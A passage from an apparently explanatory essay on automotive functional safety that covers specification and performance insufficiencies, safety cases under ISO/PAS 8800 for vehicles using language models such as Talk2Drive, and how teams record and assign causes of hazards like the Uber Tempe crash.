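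The provider of a bought-in language model may never have accepted any automotive requirement, so there may be none for it to have missed. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* raises the question of what model providers and vehicle safety engineers owe each other, but leaves it open. In practice, the manufacturer is left with the tasks it can perform, which are choosing the model, evaluating it in the vehicle and putting safeguards around it. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect its safety, so a model running on a remote server is still part of the manufacturer's analysis.

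#### The safety case

A performance insufficiency weakens the claim that a component meets its requirements. The team can support that claim with more tests and state how uncertain the result is. If the failure is also a specification insufficiency, it weakens the claim that the requirements cover the ODD. More tests against the same requirements would not support this second claim, so the evidence has to come from sources such as field data, independent reviews or a search for objects that the requirements omit.

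A safety case can show such a gap openly. The safety argument for Talk2Drive in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* divides delayed steering into delay caused by the model's response time and delay caused by misalignment. The researchers mark the goals for fine-tuning and for a safety monitor as incomplete because they found no adequate solution, so readers can see which evidence is missing.

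Koopman and Widen would also remove the words "for a given environment" from the usual definition of a safety case. A team could then no longer leave the fog bank out of its safety case on the grounds that fog lies outside the ODD. It would have to argue that the car recognises fog and responds safely or, where appropriate, that a human operator is responsible for doing so.

### Recording both causes, assigning work or starting from behaviour

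A team can record both classes, because under the 2022 definitions an insufficiency only has to contribute to the hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, any single label would have hidden a correction Uber needed to make. But a team that gives every difficult miss both labels learns nothing from them. Each label needs its own evidence, ideally a change that would have prevented the failure with everything else kept the same.

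A team can also use the classes to assign work, without making any claim about the true nature of the failure. For the boar, one engineer adds boar to the list. Another retrains the detector without any deer and measures how many deer it still reports as obstacles. If it finds almost none, it generalises poorly to unfamiliar animals, and a longer list will not be enough. The team can change the class when the results arrive. However, the team may choose the class with the cheaper task, especially when two companies share the bill.

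Describing a hazard by the vehicle's behaviour, without classifying its cause, avoids the dispute at the start of a project. "The car keeps its speed while a person crosses its lane" would have been a valid hazard for Uber's engineers whether the cause was the classifier, the discarded history or the missing goal. Nolte and colleagues still expect separate analyses under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to follow, because engineers cannot tell from the behaviour alone what to repair.

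For systems with separate elements, the most useful order is to describe the hazardous behaviour, record every contribution supported by evidence, and then assign the work. For an end-to-end model or a closed language model, the engineers may be unable to test the contributions one at a time. "Cause unknown" is then a more accurate entry than either class, and the engineers can still measure the behaviour, restrict the function and add an independent safeguard.
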